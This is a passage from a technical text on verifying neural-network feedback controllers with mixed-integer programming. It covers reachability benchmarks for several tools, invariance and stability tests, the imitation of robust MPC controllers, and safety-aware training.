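| Cruise control | 12.3 s | 0.0134 | 110.9 s | 0.0132 | 4.8 s | 684,160 |
| TORA | 562 s | 0.666 | 984 s | 0.643 | not proved | 603 |
| Car, 50 steps | 3,941 s | 0.0000156 | 16,348 s | 0.0000098 | crashed | – |

CORA was the fastest tool on the problems it could solve. It proved the cruise-control property despite the enormous volume of its set because the property involves only some of the state variables. On TORA, where the property involves all of them, its set was too large to prove the property. The MILP methods proved every property, and OvertPoly took about a tenth to half as long as OVERTVerify on the three harder problems.

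This speed comes with lower accuracy when the MILPs cover many steps. In an aircraft-attitude problem with six state variables, OVERTVerify took more than three hours with three steps unrolled, while OvertPoly took less than three hours even with 20. At 20 steps, however, OvertPoly's sets were several orders of magnitude larger.

Much of OvertPoly's speed comes from leaving out irrelevant constraints. The cruise-control system has six state variables, but the update of each depends on only two or three. Including only the parts of the model that affect the variable being bounded reduced the running time from 186 to 12 seconds. Tighter neuron bounds from CROWN helped less. On TORA, they reduced the number of ReLUs that needed binary variables from 126 to 53, but reduced the running time by only 13%. On the car problem, only five ReLUs needed binary variables even without CROWN, so it made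 almost no difference.

OvertPoly's developers produced these results, and one of them also developed OVERT and TTT. They ran CORA with the lowest-precision settings that still proved each property, but CORA has many settings, and an expert might find better ones.

### Invariance and stability

Reachable sets cover a fixed number of steps, whereas an invariant set gives a guarantee for all future steps. A set S is invariant if every state in S leads to a next state that is also in S, so a system that starts in S never leaves it.

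For a polytope S = {x : Fⱼ·x ≤ 1 for j = 1, …, p}, invariance is a containment test. It holds exactly when

max { Fⱼ·(Ax + Bf(x)) : x ∈ S } ≤ 1 for every j.

Testing whether a polytope S is invariant takes one MILP per facet, with a single copy of the network. There is no wrapping effect, because the test always starts from S itself. Finding a suitable S is the hard part. If the test fails, S is not invariant, but a different polytope may be.

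To prove that the state also moves towards the origin, we need a measure of distance that shrinks. Let S be bounded with the origin in its interior, and define Ψ(x) as the largest of the numbers Fⱼ·x, so that S contains the states with Ψ(x) ≤ 1. We want to show that Ψ(x(t+1)) ≤ λΨ(x(t)) for some λ < 1. For each facet j, a MILP maximises

Fⱼ·(Ax + Bf(x)) − λτ subject to x ∈ S and τ ≥ Fᵢ·x for every i.

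The variable τ has a negative weight, so the solver sets it to its smallest feasible value, Ψ(x). This requires no extra binary variables. If every maximum is at most 0, the state converges to the origin.

Solver tolerances cause a difficulty here. If f(0) = 0, the objective is 0 at x = 0, so even a successful proof has a maximum of exactly 0, and the solver's dual bound may be slightly above it. Suppose it proves only a bound η > 0, with λ + η ≤ 1. Then Ψ(x(t+1)) ≤ λΨ(x(t)) + η, and repeating this inequality gives

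Ψ(x(t)) ≤ λᵗΨ(x(0)) + η/(1 − λ).

With λ = 0.9 and η = 0.00001, the state ends up in, or arbitrarily close to, a copy of S scaled by 0.0001, which is often as good as convergence in practice.

Another approach trains a network to imitate an existing controller with a known guarantee. In *Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Schwan, Jones and Kuhn use a robust form of model predictive control, which keeps the system stable if a disturbance changes each control input by at most γ̂. They compute the largest difference γ between the two controllers' outputs over the states in X. If γ ≤ γ̂ and the robust controller's guarantee holds on X, the network also keeps the system stable, because its error is a disturbance that the original controller can tolerate.

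Finding γ is a support-function problem for the difference between the two controllers, with two directions per control input. The MILP has to contain the original controller, whose action is the solution of a quadratic optimisation problem. Schwan and colleagues encode its optimality conditions. For each inequality constraint, either its slack or its multiplier has to be zero, and a binary β selects which:

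0 ≤ multiplier ≤ Mβ and 0 ≤ slack ≤ M(1 − β).

As with the neuron bounds, a value of M that is too small removes valid solutions and can make the proof wrong. Representing a limit on the control action takes two ReLUs, as hard tanh does. Schwan and colleagues also give conditions that prove stability without a robust controller, but checking them requires solving a mixed-integer quadratic program.

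*Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2022) extends the comparison with an existing controller to systems whose matrices A and B are uncertain and may change at every step. It derives a condition on the worst-case difference between the network and the original controller, and computes that difference with a MILP. If the condition holds, the state enters a small set around the origin and stays there.

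S remains invariant under the network if its imitation error is small enough. Suppose the original controller achieves Ψ(x(t+1)) ≤ λΨ(x(t)), and replacing it with the network adds an error e to the action. Since Ψ(v + w) ≤ Ψ(v) + Ψ(w), the error adds at most Ψ(Be) to the right-hand side. If λ = 0.9 and Ψ(Be) never exceeds 0.02, S remains invariant and the state approaches a copy of S one fifth the size. If B can be any weighted average of known matrices Bᵢ, checking the error bound for each Bᵢ is enough, because Ψ is convex. Each pair of facet j and matrix Bᵢ gives one direction, BᵢᵀFⱼ, in which to bound the error.

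### Training for safety

If a trained controller fails these tests, we can include the safety requirement in training. For a safe set with constraints cᵢ·y ≤ rᵢ, let Uᵢ be a fast upper bound on ρ(cᵢ) from interval arithmetic or linear bound propagation. We add the penalty

Σᵢ max(0, Uᵢ − rᵢ)

to the usual training loss. As with Tsay's penalties, the training program can differentiate this one and adjust the weights to move the enclosure into the safe set. For a feedback system, Uᵢ can bound the state after one or several steps.

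Once training ends, a MILP checks the requirement exactly. The network may pass this check even if the penalty is still positive, because Uᵢ is usually larger than ρ(cᵢ). We can see the difference by changing the first output of the running example to y₁ = v·h₁ − 2h₂, where v is a weight that training can adjust, and requiring y₁ ≤ 0.4.

| Method | Upper bound on y₁ for 0 < v < 2 | Largest v that it can certify |
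|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | v | 0.4 |
| LP relaxation | 3v/4 | about 0.53 |
| MILP | v/2 | 0.8 |

If training continues until the interval bound meets the limit, v falls to 0.4, although 0.8 would already be safe. The network may perform its task less well for no gain in safety. Occasional checks with a MILP allow training to stop earlier.

If the MILP finds a violation, we can add its maximiser x\* to the training data with a penalty on cᵢ·f(x\*) and train again. The penalty uses cᵢ·f(x\*) because, when x\* is unique, its gradient with respect to the weights, with x\* held fixed, equals the gradient of ρ(cᵢ). In the example, x\* = 1/2 and h₁ = 1/2, so lowering v by 0.1 lowers the maximum by 0.05. Schwan and colleagues describe a similar process in work that trains a function to prove stability, where a verifier finds points at which the function fails and a learner then looks for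 a new function. They note that this process is not guaranteed to converge. Even a small change to the weights invalidates the old neuron bounds, so the final network needs its own complete check.
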